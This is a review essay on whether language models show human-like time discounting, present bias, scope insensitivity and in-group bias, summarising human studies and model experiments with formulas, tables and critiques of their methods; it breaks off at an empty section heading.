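# Time preference, scope sensitivity and parochial bias in language models' moral judgments

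## The three human patterns and how they are tested

In recent years researchers have given large language models tests that psychologists and economists devised for people. The tests involve choices such as money now or more money later, one victim or many, and a life in one country or in another. People tend to be impatient, respond weakly to the number of lives or animals at stake, and favour members of their own group. The question is whether language models answer in the same way, answer as a more patient and impartial person would, or differ from people in some other direction.

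The human results need careful review before they are compared with those of models, because some are more contested than their fame suggests, and the comparison can be no more reliable than the human results it uses.

### Money now or money later

A *discount rate* measures how fast the value of a benefit falls as its delay grows. Researchers mostly describe that fall with one of two formulas, both of which appear in *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination*. Write r for the amount, d for the delay, V for what the delayed amount is worth today and k for the discount rate:

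- exponential: V = r × e^(−kd)
- hyperbolic: V = r / (1 + kd)

Paul Samuelson introduced the exponential version to economics in 1937. He thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*), but economists adopted the model almost at once, largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest.

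Under the exponential formula, each extra day of delay removes the same percentage of the remaining value, whether that day is tomorrow or ten years off. Under the hyperbolic formula, the percentage is highest at first and falls as the delay grows. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* derives the rate of loss after a delay d as k/(1 + kd). With k = 0.013 per day, a reward loses about 1.3 percent of its value on the first day and about 0.23 percent a day after a year.

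*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) compares models with a human discount rate of 0.013. That rate comes from the control group in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (Kirby, Petry and Bickel, 1999). In that study, 60 controls and 56 heroin addicts chose between receiving $11 to $80 immediately and $25 to $85 after a delay of one week to six months, with a one-in-six chance of receiving one of their choices. The addicts' discount rates were on average twice as high as the controls'.

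Take someone with the controls' rate, and offer $80 today or $100 in 30 days. The hyperbolic formula puts the delayed $100 at 100 / (1 + 0.013 × 30), about $72, so the $80 wins. Now add 365 days to both dates. The $80 is worth 80 / (1 + 0.013 × 365), about $13.90, and the $100 is worth 100 / (1 + 0.013 × 395), about $16.30. The $100 wins. The wait between the two rewards is 30 days in both cases, yet the choice has reversed. (With these numbers the switch comes once both dates have moved by about 43 days.)

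An exponential chooser with a single k never reverses its preference when both dates are pushed back equally, because the added delay multiplies both values by the same factor. Given a choice between $80 and $100 a month later, a chooser with k above about 0.0074 per day takes the $80 however far off the two dates are, and one with a lower k always takes the $100.

A steep discount rate is different from *present bias*, which is extra weight on immediate outcomes. Present bias shows when delaying both options by the same amount reverses a person's choice. Someone who discounts exponentially with a k of 0.05 per day values $100 in 30 days at about $22, so they are very impatient but have no present bias. The questionnaire behind the 0.013 figure cannot separate steep discounting from present bias, because every question offers one of the rewards immediately. Fitting the hyperbolic formula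 to the answers assumes the reversal without observing it.

Kirby and Herrnstein made the classic observation of the reversal in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995). They offered 36 people choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, and varied the delays. As both delays shrank, 34 people switched from the larger reward to the smaller one. Other experimenters have found the same reversal in pigeons. *It will be worth it, in the end* derives it from a "quasi-hyperbolic" formula, which makes a one-off cut to the value of everything that is not immediate, so the exact hyperbolic shape is not essential.

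Frederick and colleagues point out that such experiments compare choices people make at one time about nearer and farther dates. That the same people would change their minds as a date approached is an inference. Daniel Read's team tested it in a study described in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. They asked 201 Americans to choose between $20 in three weeks and $21 in five weeks, then asked again three weeks later, when the $20 was available immediately. As many people had become more patient as had become less patient, and slightly fewer took the $20 than before. Read's team acknowledge the widespread evidence for present bias. Still, a model that shows no present bias over money may be closer to people than the standard account implies.

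Human discount rates also depend on how the question is worded. When Frederick and Read asked what sum in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, the median answer was $10,000, which makes a future dollar worth a hundredth of a present one. When they asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median was $50, which makes a future dollar worth half a present one. The size of the sums matters too. In a 1981 study by Richard Thaler, people on average treated $15 now as equal to $60 in a year, but $3,000 now as equal to $4,000 in a year. Comparing a model's k with a human k is therefore not very informative unless the amounts, delays and question format match.

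### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

*Scope sensitivity* is how far a judgment changes with the number of people or animals affected. A study by Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), made the lack of scope sensitivity famous. In 1991 they recruited shoppers at two malls in and near Atlanta and asked how much they would pay for wire-net covers over waste-oil holding ponds, where migrating waterfowl were dying. They randomly gave each shopper one of three questionnaires, which differed in how many birds the covers would save.

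| Birds saved | Share of the bird population, as worded | Mean offer | Median offer | Standard deviation | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1%" | $80 | $25 | $187 | 288 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1%" | $78 | $25 | $132 | 286 |
| 200,000 | "about 2%" | $88 | $25 | $166 | 281 |

Each shopper saw only one of the three numbers of birds. A hundredfold increase in that number raised the mean offer by a tenth and did not change the median.

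Psychologists often express such a difference as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The averages for the smallest and largest groups differ by $8, and the spread (the pooled standard deviation) is about $177, so d is about 0.05. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly lie between about −$21 and +$37, so the survey is consistent with a modest rise, but not with one even roughly proportional to the number of birds.

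Cohen's d can be misleading when the respondent is a language model, because a trivial difference produces a huge d if the answers are very uniform. People's answers to the birds question ranged from $0 to $1,550, but a model that receives the same prompt repeatedly may give almost the same figure every time. If the standard deviation were $2, the same $8 difference would give a d of 4.

Exxon paid for the birds study after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when the company expected to face damage claims based on surveys of this kind. The researchers state that Exxon did not influence the choice of topics or the conduct of the work. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, objects to the percentages shown beside the bird numbers in the second column of the table, because shoppers who attended to them were comparing tiny fractions of the bird population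 that differed only slightly. When Carson trimmed the extreme offers and related the rest to those percentages, the offers rose by about $8.50 for each percentage point, a statistically significant slope. Even so, Carson concedes that the study probably counts as evidence of scope insensitivity. Carson's larger complaint is that critics of the survey method treated it as nearly the only evidence, when more than 30 other tests with separate groups of respondents existed. Carson attributes most failures to vague descriptions and hurried interviews. More recently, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway and got an ambiguous result from their baseline analysis.

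One explanation for flat answers, from Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, is that people are paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing, or "warm glow", which does not grow with the number of birds.

The study's design suggests a simpler difficulty, because the shoppers were in *separate evaluation*, each judging one option alone. Two thousand dead birds sounds like a great many to someone who has no other figure to compare it with. In *joint evaluation*, a person judges the options side by side, and the difference in numbers is hard to miss. Kahneman argued in the 1980s that survey researchers had overlooked scope insensitivity because they asked each respondent about several sizes of the same good. Delay has a similar pattern. In a 1988 study that Frederick and colleagues cite, people who judged a single outcome cared much less about its timing than people who compared two.

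Both designs can be used to test models. A fresh conversation for each number gives separate evaluation, and one prompt with both numbers gives joint evaluation. A model that reliably saves 200 people over 100 when both figures appear in one sentence has passed an easier test than the one the shoppers failed. Researchers also dispute the human evidence for a closely related pattern, the *identifiable victim effect*, in which people give more to one described person than to a group known only through statistics.

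### One's own and outsiders

*Parochial bias* means giving more weight to members of one's own group, or to people nearby, than to outsiders. The group can be a family or a nation, but it can also be based on a trivial distinction. In Henri Tajfel's experiments of the early 1970s, researchers divided schoolboys into two groups, supposedly by which of two painters they preferred. The boys gave more money to anonymous members of their own group than to members of the other.

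Researchers can measure parochial bias with a dilemma in which the respondent saves either one compatriot or one foreigner, with age, need and the chance of success held equal. A single choice shows whom the respondent favours, but not how strongly. To measure the strength of the preference, the researcher raises the number of foreigners until the choice flips. Someone who saves one compatriot over three foreigners, but not over five, weights the compatriot between three and five times as heavily as a foreigner. The researcher must also swap the labels "compatriot" and "foreigner", in case the answer depended on the order of the options or some unstated difference between the two countries.

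In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave similar paired prompts to 20 models. Each of their 30,000 tests has a control version and a treatment version, nearly identical except for the element that should provoke the bias. The most common form of the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger answer, so answers of 6 and 3 on a seven-point scale score 0.5. In-group bias averaged 0.41 across the models, among the highest of the 30 biases tested, and hyperbolic discounting averaged 0.24. In-group bias varied widely between models, with GPT-4o scoring 0.00 and the small Llama 3.1 8B scoring 0.85. The tests used 2024 models and involved management decisions, which are very different from life-and-death decisions.

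The management setting did give the model a role, with colleagues and an employer, which a bare dilemma does not. Without a role, a language model has no country or family of its own, so "its own group" has no obvious meaning. Researchers can tell the model whom to speak for, or they can give it no identity and test whether it consistently favours some nationality. The second design detects unequal weights, which is not quite the own-group favouritism Tajfel found in the schoolboys.

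### What would count as an error

Preferring money now is often sensible, because money in hand earns interest, inflation erodes a fixed future sum, and a promised payment may never arrive. Frederick and colleagues use *time discounting* for the combined effect of all reasons for caring less about the future, and reserve *time preference* for the preference for immediate over delayed welfare. Experiments on money measure time discounting. In one experiment they describe, 82 percent of respondents chose 100 florins immediately over 110 florins in a month, but only 39 percent did when each payment had a 50 percent chance of being made. Much of the apparent impatience may have been a preference for certainty. Frederick and colleagues think some studies might show no pure time preference if such factors were removed.

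These excuses have limits. A person who takes $80 now over a certain $100 in 30 days turns down a 25 percent return in a month, far above ordinary interest rates. That is hard to defend for anyone who has savings and does not doubt the payment. The reversal looks worse, because the person makes a plan and then abandons it with no new information. Yet people who reverse do not necessarily see an error, and Frederick and colleagues stress that such choices need not break any principle the choosers think they should uphold.

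Philosophers and economists disagree about *pure time preference*, which is counting a person's welfare for less only because it comes later. The economist Arthur Pigou blamed it on a defective "telescopic faculty" that shows us future pleasures on a diminished scale. Derek Parfit defended a version of it, arguing that no enduring self owns all of a person's future welfare. A distant future self shares fewer of one's present hopes, plans and loves, so he thought it not irrational to care somewhat less about that self. Frederick later found no link between people's discount rates and how similar they felt to their past and future selves. This counts against Parfit's idea as an explanation of behaviour, but does not refute his argument about what is rational. That argument does not extend easily to strangers not yet born, whom people also discount in surveys, because their claim does not depend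 on a connection to anyone's present self.

At a minimum, a larger amount of a good thing should not be valued less than a smaller amount. Carson insists that economic theory adds little to this, since it predicts the direction of the change but not its size. If willingness to pay rose in proportion to the number of birds, a household that would pay $80 for 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 for 200,000, and the amount would soon exceed everything it owns. This limit does not apply to saving lives when the rescuer gives up nothing extra to save more of them. Many philosophers hold that each life then counts equally, so that a hundred deaths are a hundred times as bad as one. Others reject simply adding up the deaths, and a few deny that the rescuer must save the larger group at all.

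Favouring one's own is just as contested. *Impartial beneficence* is the view that everyone's welfare should count equally, however distant the person. Defenders of special duties reply that a parent who saves two strangers instead of their own child has failed as a parent. That argument depends on a relationship, though, so it does little to justify a judge who values one nationality above another without having ties to either.

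A gap between a model and the human average does not by itself show that the model is wrong or that it has corrected a human error. A model that waits for $100 when people would take $80 sooner may have the arithmetic right, but it would still be a poor stand-in for human subjects in a survey. Inconsistency is easier to fault, because no theory of time, numbers or loyalty justifies changing an answer when the two options swap places on the page.

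### How a model comes by its answers

Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which produces a *base model*. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style. In *instruction tuning*, developers then train it on examples of requests with suitable replies. Next comes *learning from human ratings*, in which people compare alternative replies and training makes replies like the ones they rated highly more likely. Many recent models also go through *reasoning training*, in which the model works through problems at length and training rewards it for reaching correct results. A model with this training is a *reasoning model*. An ordinary model told to think step by step also writes out its working, but it is not a reasoning model. All training after the text-prediction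 stage is called *post-training*.

Malberg and colleagues think human biases probably enter through this process, since people wrote the text, the instructions and the ratings. The process could also counteract those biases, because the text includes economics textbooks and appeals to help distant strangers, and a rater may well prefer a reply that recommends saving over one that recommends spending.

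The last step is to treat the model's output as a choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues set out the standard method for money. Each option has an amount r and a delay t. The researcher multiplies the amount by a weight that depends on the delay, V = λ(t) × r, assumes that the model picks the option with the higher V, and looks for the weights that best fit its answers. A discount rate is one way to summarise those weights. The same method is used for people, but Kirby, Petry and Bickel's subjects might really have had to wait for their money, whereas a model receives no money and does no waiting. In a *forced choice*, a question with two options and no neutral answer, the model also has to name one even if it has nothing like a preference between them.

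Researchers can at least check whether the answers behave like choices. The answers should stay the same when the options are reordered, which is why Malberg and colleagues reversed the order in a random half of their tests. They should also agree with the reasons the model writes down, but in some of Rios-Sialer and colleagues' trials they did not. The researchers told Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, to answer as a heroin-dependent patient and to reason before choosing. Offered $47 today or $924 in 160 days, it took the $47. At $925 it switched to waiting, although its written reasoning still supported taking the $47. The switch alone would not be a fault, since any consistent chooser has to switch at some amount. In another trial the model wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then selected $280 in 19 days. The larger Qwen3-8B, in the same role, chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it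 could have had the same $54 at once, a choice that no positive discount rate can produce.

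## Money now or later: chat models from 2023 to early 2025

Between 2023 and early 2025, several teams gave the money-now-or-later test to chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced all of the models tested, so the results are historical. Two of the teams concluded that models were less patient than people. That conclusion depends on which people are used for comparison and on whether the models were weighing the amounts at all.

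### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as survey respondents

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, wanted to know whether a language model could stand in for people in market research. They tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Each question offered 1,000 tokens in one month or a larger number of tokens later. (The tokens are an invented currency, which spared the researchers from converting money between countries.) The gap between the two payments ran from 1 to 36 months, and a yearly interest rate i between 5 and 200 percent set the size of the later one:

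later payment = 1,000 × (1 + i)^(gap in months / 12)

The later payment ranged from 1,050 tokens at the lowest interest rate to 3,000 at the highest for a one-year gap, and from 1,157 to 27,000 for a three-year gap. Nine gaps and seven interest rates made 63 questions, which the researchers asked in 22 languages. They asked GPT-3.5 each question 100 times and GPT-4, which cost about 30 times as much, 10 times. They changed the order of the options in half the trials. The models sometimes replied that an AI has no preferences, so the researchers added a message to the conversation history in which the model appeared to have already agreed to take part.

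GPT-3.5 took the later payment 22 percent of the time and GPT-4 16 percent. Those shares mean little alone because many of the offers were poor, such as 1,004 tokens in two months against 1,000 in one. Better offers changed GPT-4's answers, but GPT-3.5's share hardly moved as the return for waiting rose from 5 to 200 percent a year. For a given language and time between payments, an extra 1,000 tokens raised GPT-3.5's chance of waiting by about 0.1 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

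Goli and Singh call this a *lexicographic preference*. The chooser compares the dates first and considers the amounts only when the dates are the same, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. To check that GPT-3.5 could compare amounts, they offered it a choice between 1,000 tokens and a larger sum, up to 7,376, on the same date. It chose the larger sum 74 percent of the time.

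The label "lexicographic" fits GPT-3.5 only loosely. A strict lexicographic chooser would never wait, and would always take the larger of two payments due on the same day. GPT-3.5 waited in about a fifth of the trials, and when the dates matched it took the smaller payment about a quarter of the time. Goli and Singh therefore use a looser definition, under which the amounts affect the odds of each choice only when the dates match. Even then, the amounts had a weak effect. Their regression implies that GPT-3.5 took the larger sum about 71 percent of the time when the two were nearly equal, and about 79 percent when one was seven times the other. A simpler reading is that GPT-3.5 barely considered the amounts in this format and mostly favoured the earlier payment.

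Either way, a discount rate fitted to GPT-3.5's answers would mean little. Researchers find a discount rate by raising the later payment until the chooser switches to waiting. Someone who prefers 1,000 tokens now to 1,500 in a year, but would wait for 2,000, has a yearly rate between 50 and 100 percent. GPT-3.5 had no switching point. A fitting program might still return a rate, but it would predict that GPT-3.5 responds to better offers, which it did not. Goli and Singh therefore did not fit one.

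They did fit one to GPT-4, using an exponential formula with a yearly rate δ:

value = amount / (1 + δ)^(delay in months / 12)

They added a second parameter, for noise, so that the model usually but not always takes the option with the higher value. The estimated discount rates were roughly 170 to 220 percent a year. At 200 percent, 1,000 tokens a year from now are worth 333 today.

The range comes from comparing languages. A German speaker can say the equivalent of "I go to the cinema tomorrow", while English generally requires "will go". Earlier research had linked languages that mark the future weakly, like German, with more saving and planning among their speakers. Ten of the 22 languages mark it weakly, including Mandarin, Japanese and Malay. GPT-4's estimated rate was 172 to 195 percent in those ten and 195 to 221 percent in the other twelve. GPT-3.5 was also 2.8 percentage points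 more likely to wait in the weakly marking languages.

Both differences are in the same direction as in humans, but they are small compared with the differences between individual languages. GPT-3.5 waited in 37 percent of trials in Malay and 7 percent in Russian. The ranking of the languages also changed considerably between the two models. With only 22 languages and this much scatter, grammar is one of many possible explanations for the gap.

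GPT-4's rates are also at the limit of what the experiment could measure. No offer paid more than 200 percent a year, so a chooser with a higher rate would never have seen one worth waiting for, and an estimate above 200 percent depends heavily on the formula. The rate varied with the currency too. It was 119 percent for dollars in English and 129 percent for kroner in Danish. Studies of people had found 4 to 30 percent in dollars and 25 to 28 percent in kroner.

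When Goli and Singh told GPT-4 to think step by step before choosing, it chose the later payment 34.5 percent of the time instead of 16 percent, and its estimated discount rate fell to between 121 and 147 percent. Its written reasons focused more on risk and uncertainty as the gap between the payments grew. Some of what looks like impatience may therefore be doubt about whether the later payment would arrive, as it may be in people.

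Whether GPT-4 looks more or less patient than people depends on the human benchmark. Its discount rate of 200 percent a year looks very impatient beside the human studies that Goli and Singh cite, which all put the rate below 100 percent. But $100 in six months is worth about $58 now at GPT-4's rate and only about $30 at the rate of the control group in the heroin study, so GPT-4 looks more patient than that group. The heroin study is not obviously the better benchmark, because it used sums under $100, which people discount more steeply than large ones. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used it in 2026 when they reported that models, with rates below 0.005, were more patient than people. Part of the apparent change since 2023 may therefore come from the choice of benchmark.

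### Up to $1,000 now, or $1,000 later

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, matched the human experiment more closely. They copied the design of a 1991 study by Howard Rachlin and colleagues, in which people choose between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and an immediate payment of $0 to $1,000. One question offers $1,000 in a month or $920 now. They gave 217 such questions, 100 times each, to nine models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. One of the nine was the June 2023 version of GPT-4 that Goli and Singh had used.

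For each delay, Ross and colleagues looked for the immediate sum that a model chose over the later payment in half of its answers. If that sum was $600 for a five-year delay, $1,000 in five years was worth $600 now to the model. They then fitted the hyperbolic formula to these sums and compared the resulting k with that of Rachlin's subjects.

Each model first had to pass a competence test. The value it placed on the $1,000 had to fall steadily as the delay grew, and it had to prefer some money to none. Six of the nine failed. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B gave values that went up and down as the delay grew. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and the two larger Llama 2 models sometimes preferred $0 now to a positive sum in the future. A chooser that compared the dates and ignored the amounts would do the same, so the result supports Goli and Singh's finding about GPT-3.5, using a later version of the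 model and a different prompt.

Ross and colleagues report that "all LLMs" discounted more steeply than people, but this covers only the three models that passed: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The hyperbolic formula fit the two OpenAI models' answers almost perfectly, with R² values of 0.99 and 0.97 out of a potential 1. Gemini's R² was 0.57, so a single k summarizes its answers poorly.

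The experiment is well known, so the models may have read about it in training. Ross and colleagues reworded the prompts but say they cannot rule out that the models were repeating remembered results. However, simple repetition should have produced curves close to the human one, and the models' curves were steeper.

Ross and colleagues go further and call the models "much more irrational than rational" about time. This claim is harder to accept because they also concede that there is no agreed rational discount rate. At 5 percent interest, $87 invested today grows to about $1,000 in 50 years, so a model's very low value for the most distant payments may reflect ordinary interest rates. Steep discounting over the first few months would be much harder to justify.

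### The shape of the curve

Ross and colleagues fitted only the hyperbolic formula. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted both formulas and compared the fits. Most of their paper is about fitted utilities, which are numbers that summarise a model's choices among outcomes of every kind, but the experiment on time uses only choices about money.

They fixed the immediate payment at $1,000 and varied the later one from half to 30 times that amount, at delays of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's forced choices to show how the chance of waiting rises with the later payment. The point where the curve crosses 50 percent is the *indifference point*, the future sum that the model treats as equal to $1,000 now.

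Suppose the indifference point at 12 months is $1,500. A dollar a year away is then worth 1/1.5, or about 67 cents, today. Both formulas can match that one answer, but their predictions differ at longer delays. At five years, the hyperbolic formula predicts an indifference point of $3,500 and the exponential formula predicts about $7,600. Answers across many delays can therefore show which formula fits better.

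The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely and the exponential curve fitted them badly. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, tended to fit the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse. Mazeika and colleagues left models without a consistent discount curve out of the main analysis, much as Ross and colleagues dropped those that failed the competence test.

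How much weight a model gives the future depends on the steepness of its discount curve as well as the shape. Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the shape alone that larger models "place considerable weight on future value", reasoning that a hyperbolic curve flattens out at long delays. But a hyperbolic chooser with a discount parameter k of 10 per year values a dollar five years away at 2 cents, while an exponential chooser who discounts at 5 percent a year values it at 78 cents.

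In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) suggest that hyperbolic discounting in people comes from mistakes in a difficult valuation, and need not reflect a special taste for the present. They found nearly the same pattern when people did similar calculations that involved no delay. The pattern was stronger in people whose choices were inconsistent, and it grew when the researchers made the task more complex. If mistakes also explained the pattern in language models, more capable models should look less hyperbolic, since they calculate better, but Mazeika and colleagues found the reverse. Imitation of human writing would fit their trend better, but their experiment did not test that explanation.

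### Moving both dates

The test for present bias is to move both payments further into the future, and none of these experiments on models did that. Goli and Singh deliberately kept present bias out of theirs by placing even the earlier payment a month away, so they measured impatience between two future dates.

Ross and colleagues and Mazeika and colleagues always offered one payment immediately, so their experiments have the same limit as the heroin questionnaire. A chooser might want 50 percent extra for any wait of 12 months, whether it starts today or in ten years, and 250 percent extra for any wait of five years. Its answers would trace the hyperbolic curve in the example above, yet it would never reverse a choice when both dates moved by the same amount. A good fit also doesn't single out the hyperbolic formula, because researchers have modelled the human pattern with a wide range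 of functions, according to *The delay-reward heuristic*. The two experiments can still show how steeply a model discounts and how the steepness changes with the wait.

*CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments adapted for language models, came closer to measuring present bias. One question offers $500 in 12 months or $600 in 24 months, and comparing the answer with a choice between $500 now and $600 in 12 months could reveal a reversal. But the paper publishes only a single time-discounting score that combines this question with several others, so readers cannot isolate present bias.

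Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models directly for preference reversals. In one version of each test, the model chooses between a small immediate reward and a larger later one. In the other, both rewards lie far in the future. The researchers present the two versions in separate conversations, and the model answers each on a seven-point scale. A positive score means the model leaned towards the smaller reward when that reward was immediate and towards the larger one when both were distant.

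The average score was 0.24, against 0.00 for a program that answered at random, and no model scored below zero. GPT-4o scored 0.22 and GPT-4o mini 0.03. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, was at the other extreme with 0.80. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. The Llama 3.1 models with 405 billion, 70 billion and 8 billion parameters scored 0.38, 0.41 and 0.11 respectively. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.00, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the survey's tests, so its score is weak evidence of consistency.

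The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.39. That is hard to reconcile with a lexicographic preference, because a chooser who always takes the earlier payment never reverses. This version was newer than the one Goli and Singh tested, and it was free to reason before it answered, whereas they had told theirs to reply with only a number.

These scores are evidence of present bias, but we cannot tell from an average of 0.24 how often a model changed its choice. Under the survey's usual formula, a model would score 0.25 if it moved from 3 to 4 on the scale in every test, which weakens its preference without reversing it. It would score about the same if it swung from 1 to 7 in three tests out of ten and did not move in the rest. Phi-3.5's average of 0.80 requires reversals in more than two-fifths of the tests, because the score is 0.75 for a move from 1 to the midpoint of 4, which is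 not a reversal, and 0.86 for a swing from one end of the scale to the other. Malberg and colleagues did not give the tests to people, so we don't know whether any of these models was more present-biased than humans are.

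## Money now or later: the models of 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments don't consistently show that language models have become more patient since 2023, when GPT-4 discounted the future steeply. In 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues reported that models discount the future three to eight times less steeply than people, but the same paper contains results that point the other way. Other recent experiments found models that looked extremely impatient or had no stable discount rate.

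### The Kirby questionnaire

Researchers still widely use Kirby's 27-item questionnaire from the heroin study. A typical item is a choice between $80 today and $85 in 157 days, according to *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025).

Each question has a break-even discount rate, at which the hyperbolic formula makes the two options equally good:

break-even k = (later sum / immediate sum − 1) / delay in days

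The break-even rate is about 0.0004 for the choice between $80 today and $85 in 157 days, and about 0.25 for the choice between $31 today and $85 in a week. Someone with a k of 0.013, the human controls' value, takes the $80 in the first choice and waits for the $85 in the second. Most of the remaining questions have break-even rates between these two. A consistent person takes the money now up to some break-even rate and waits above it, and their k lies near that switch.

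Few people are perfectly consistent. The scorer therefore tries a series of candidate rates, counts how many of the 27 answers each one predicts, and keeps the best. The standard procedure, which *Stress hormones predict hyperbolic time-discount rates six months later in adults* (2011) describes, does this separately for small, medium and large sums and then averages the three rates. Rios-Sialer and colleagues give a single rate for each model:

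| Respondent | k per day | Answers that fit k |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin patient | 0.0041 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin patient | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 96% |
| Human heroin patients | 0.025 | 94% |

At a k of 0.0016, $100 in a year is worth about $63 today. At the human controls' rate it is worth about $17.

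This is limited evidence about language models in general. Two of the four models are small Qwen models from Alibaba, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the paper lists the Gemini and Claude models without version numbers. The researchers also told the Qwen models to answer as "a 35-year-old adult with a stable job and average finances", which describes someone with no pressing need for cash. In that role, the Qwen models' rates were five to eight times lower than the human controls'. The low end of the "three to eight" range comes from Qwen3-4B in the role of a heroin patient.

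A low score can also come from ignoring the dates rather than from patience. In this questionnaire, the shortest waits bring the largest percentage gains, so a model that compared only the sums could still look consistent. If it waited whenever the later sum was more than 15 percent larger, its answers would fit a k of 0.0016 perfectly. But it would have no discount rate, because its threshold would be 15 percent whether the wait was a week or a year.

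### The same questions with other sums

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then kept the immediate sum and the delay from each of the 27 questions and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the exact dollar amount at which each model's choice flipped. The break-even formula turns that amount into a k.

Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 of the 27 questions. The median k was 0.018 and the mean was 0.076. The questionnaire had made this model look five times as patient as people, but the median from the search is slightly above the human controls' rate. (Kirby's subjects did not go through such a search, so the comparison is loose.)

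The two results are compatible, because the questionnaire offers only one later sum for each wait. A model that takes $85 in a week over $31 today has a k below 0.25 for that week. If the least it would wait for is $60, its k is about 0.13, but the questionnaire can't measure this.

Qwen3-8B had a switching point on only 8 of the 27 questions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat a missing switching point as a sign of extreme impatience, since the model refused even 20 times the money. Impatience cannot explain all 19 missing points, because Qwen3-8B's low questionnaire score means that it accepted most of the original offers to wait. On some of the 19 questions, it would probably have waited for almost any sum.

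The researchers also had the models reason briefly before answering. This made Qwen3-4B much less willing to wait, and the number of questions with a switching point fell from 26 to 10. It chose $31 today over $85 in a week, citing possible inflation, and then turned down $620 in a week as well. The paper calls this "present bias", but the questionnaire cannot distinguish present bias from plain impatience.

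The paper also reports that step-by-step reasoning made the larger Qwen3-8B paradoxically willing to wait, but only in the role of a heroin patient. In that role it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, and it wrote about building better habits and staying focused on recovery. As an ordinary adult, Qwen3-8B had 12 switching points when it reasoned first, instead of 8, but its mean k barely changed, from 0.084 to 0.086.

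Reasoning made the models worse at simulating patients. When they answered with a single word, the heroin role multiplied both models' questionnaire k by about 1.6, not far from the twofold difference between Kirby's patients and controls. Those patients were also in treatment, as the prompt specified, and were still more impatient than the controls.

### A payment that arrives after the deadline

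Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested 30 models for a mistake about time, as distinct from a preference about how long to wait. The models chose between an investment that pays $20,000 in six months and one that pays $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also told the model to pick the option with the greatest benefit within a stated time. If that time is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives within it, so no discount rate justifies choosing the other investment. Each model answered 960 prompts, which varied the deadline, the later sum, the order of the options, their labels and the surrounding story.

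Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that always answers without reasoning at length first, chose the investment that would miss the deadline 47 to 53 percent of the time. The rate was close to half because the model almost always chose whichever option came first. Reversing the order changed its answer in at least 94 percent of cases. The original Qwen3-4B did worse, with errors rising from 55 percent at a one-year deadline to 92 percent at five years.

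The strongest models of early 2026 did far better. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose correctly 95 to 100 percent of the time.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models succeeded by using a crude rule, "under ten years means short-term", rather than by working out which payment could arrive in time. The two investments pay out at six months and ten years, so the rule and correct reasoning give the same answer at every deadline in between. The evidence for the crude rule is stronger for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which began to choose by position when the deadline was 20 or 50 years and both investments could pay. It is weak for Claude Opus 4.7, which still chose the larger sum at least 97 percent of the time. Moving the payments to two and seven years, for example, would distinguish the two explanations.

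The prompts that gave no deadline do measure patience. Under the hyperbolic formula, a chooser prefers $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months only if its discount rate k is below about 0.0015. Someone with the human controls' rate would take the $20,000. GPT-5.4 chose the $100,000 in 62.5 percent of cases, Opus 4.7 in 81 percent and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 in 94 percent. All three always chose the later payment when it was $300,000.

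This is better evidence of patience than the questionnaire, because it comes from stronger models and a different set of sums. Still, the $100,000 amounts to a return of about 18 percent a year, so a financial adviser might recommend it even to a client who isn't especially patient. One of the eight stories also stressed long-term thinking. And an average can reflect the order of the options rather than a preference between them. Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 55 percent of the time overall, but 94 percent of the time when it was listed second and 17 percent when it was listed first.

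### Steering time preference from inside

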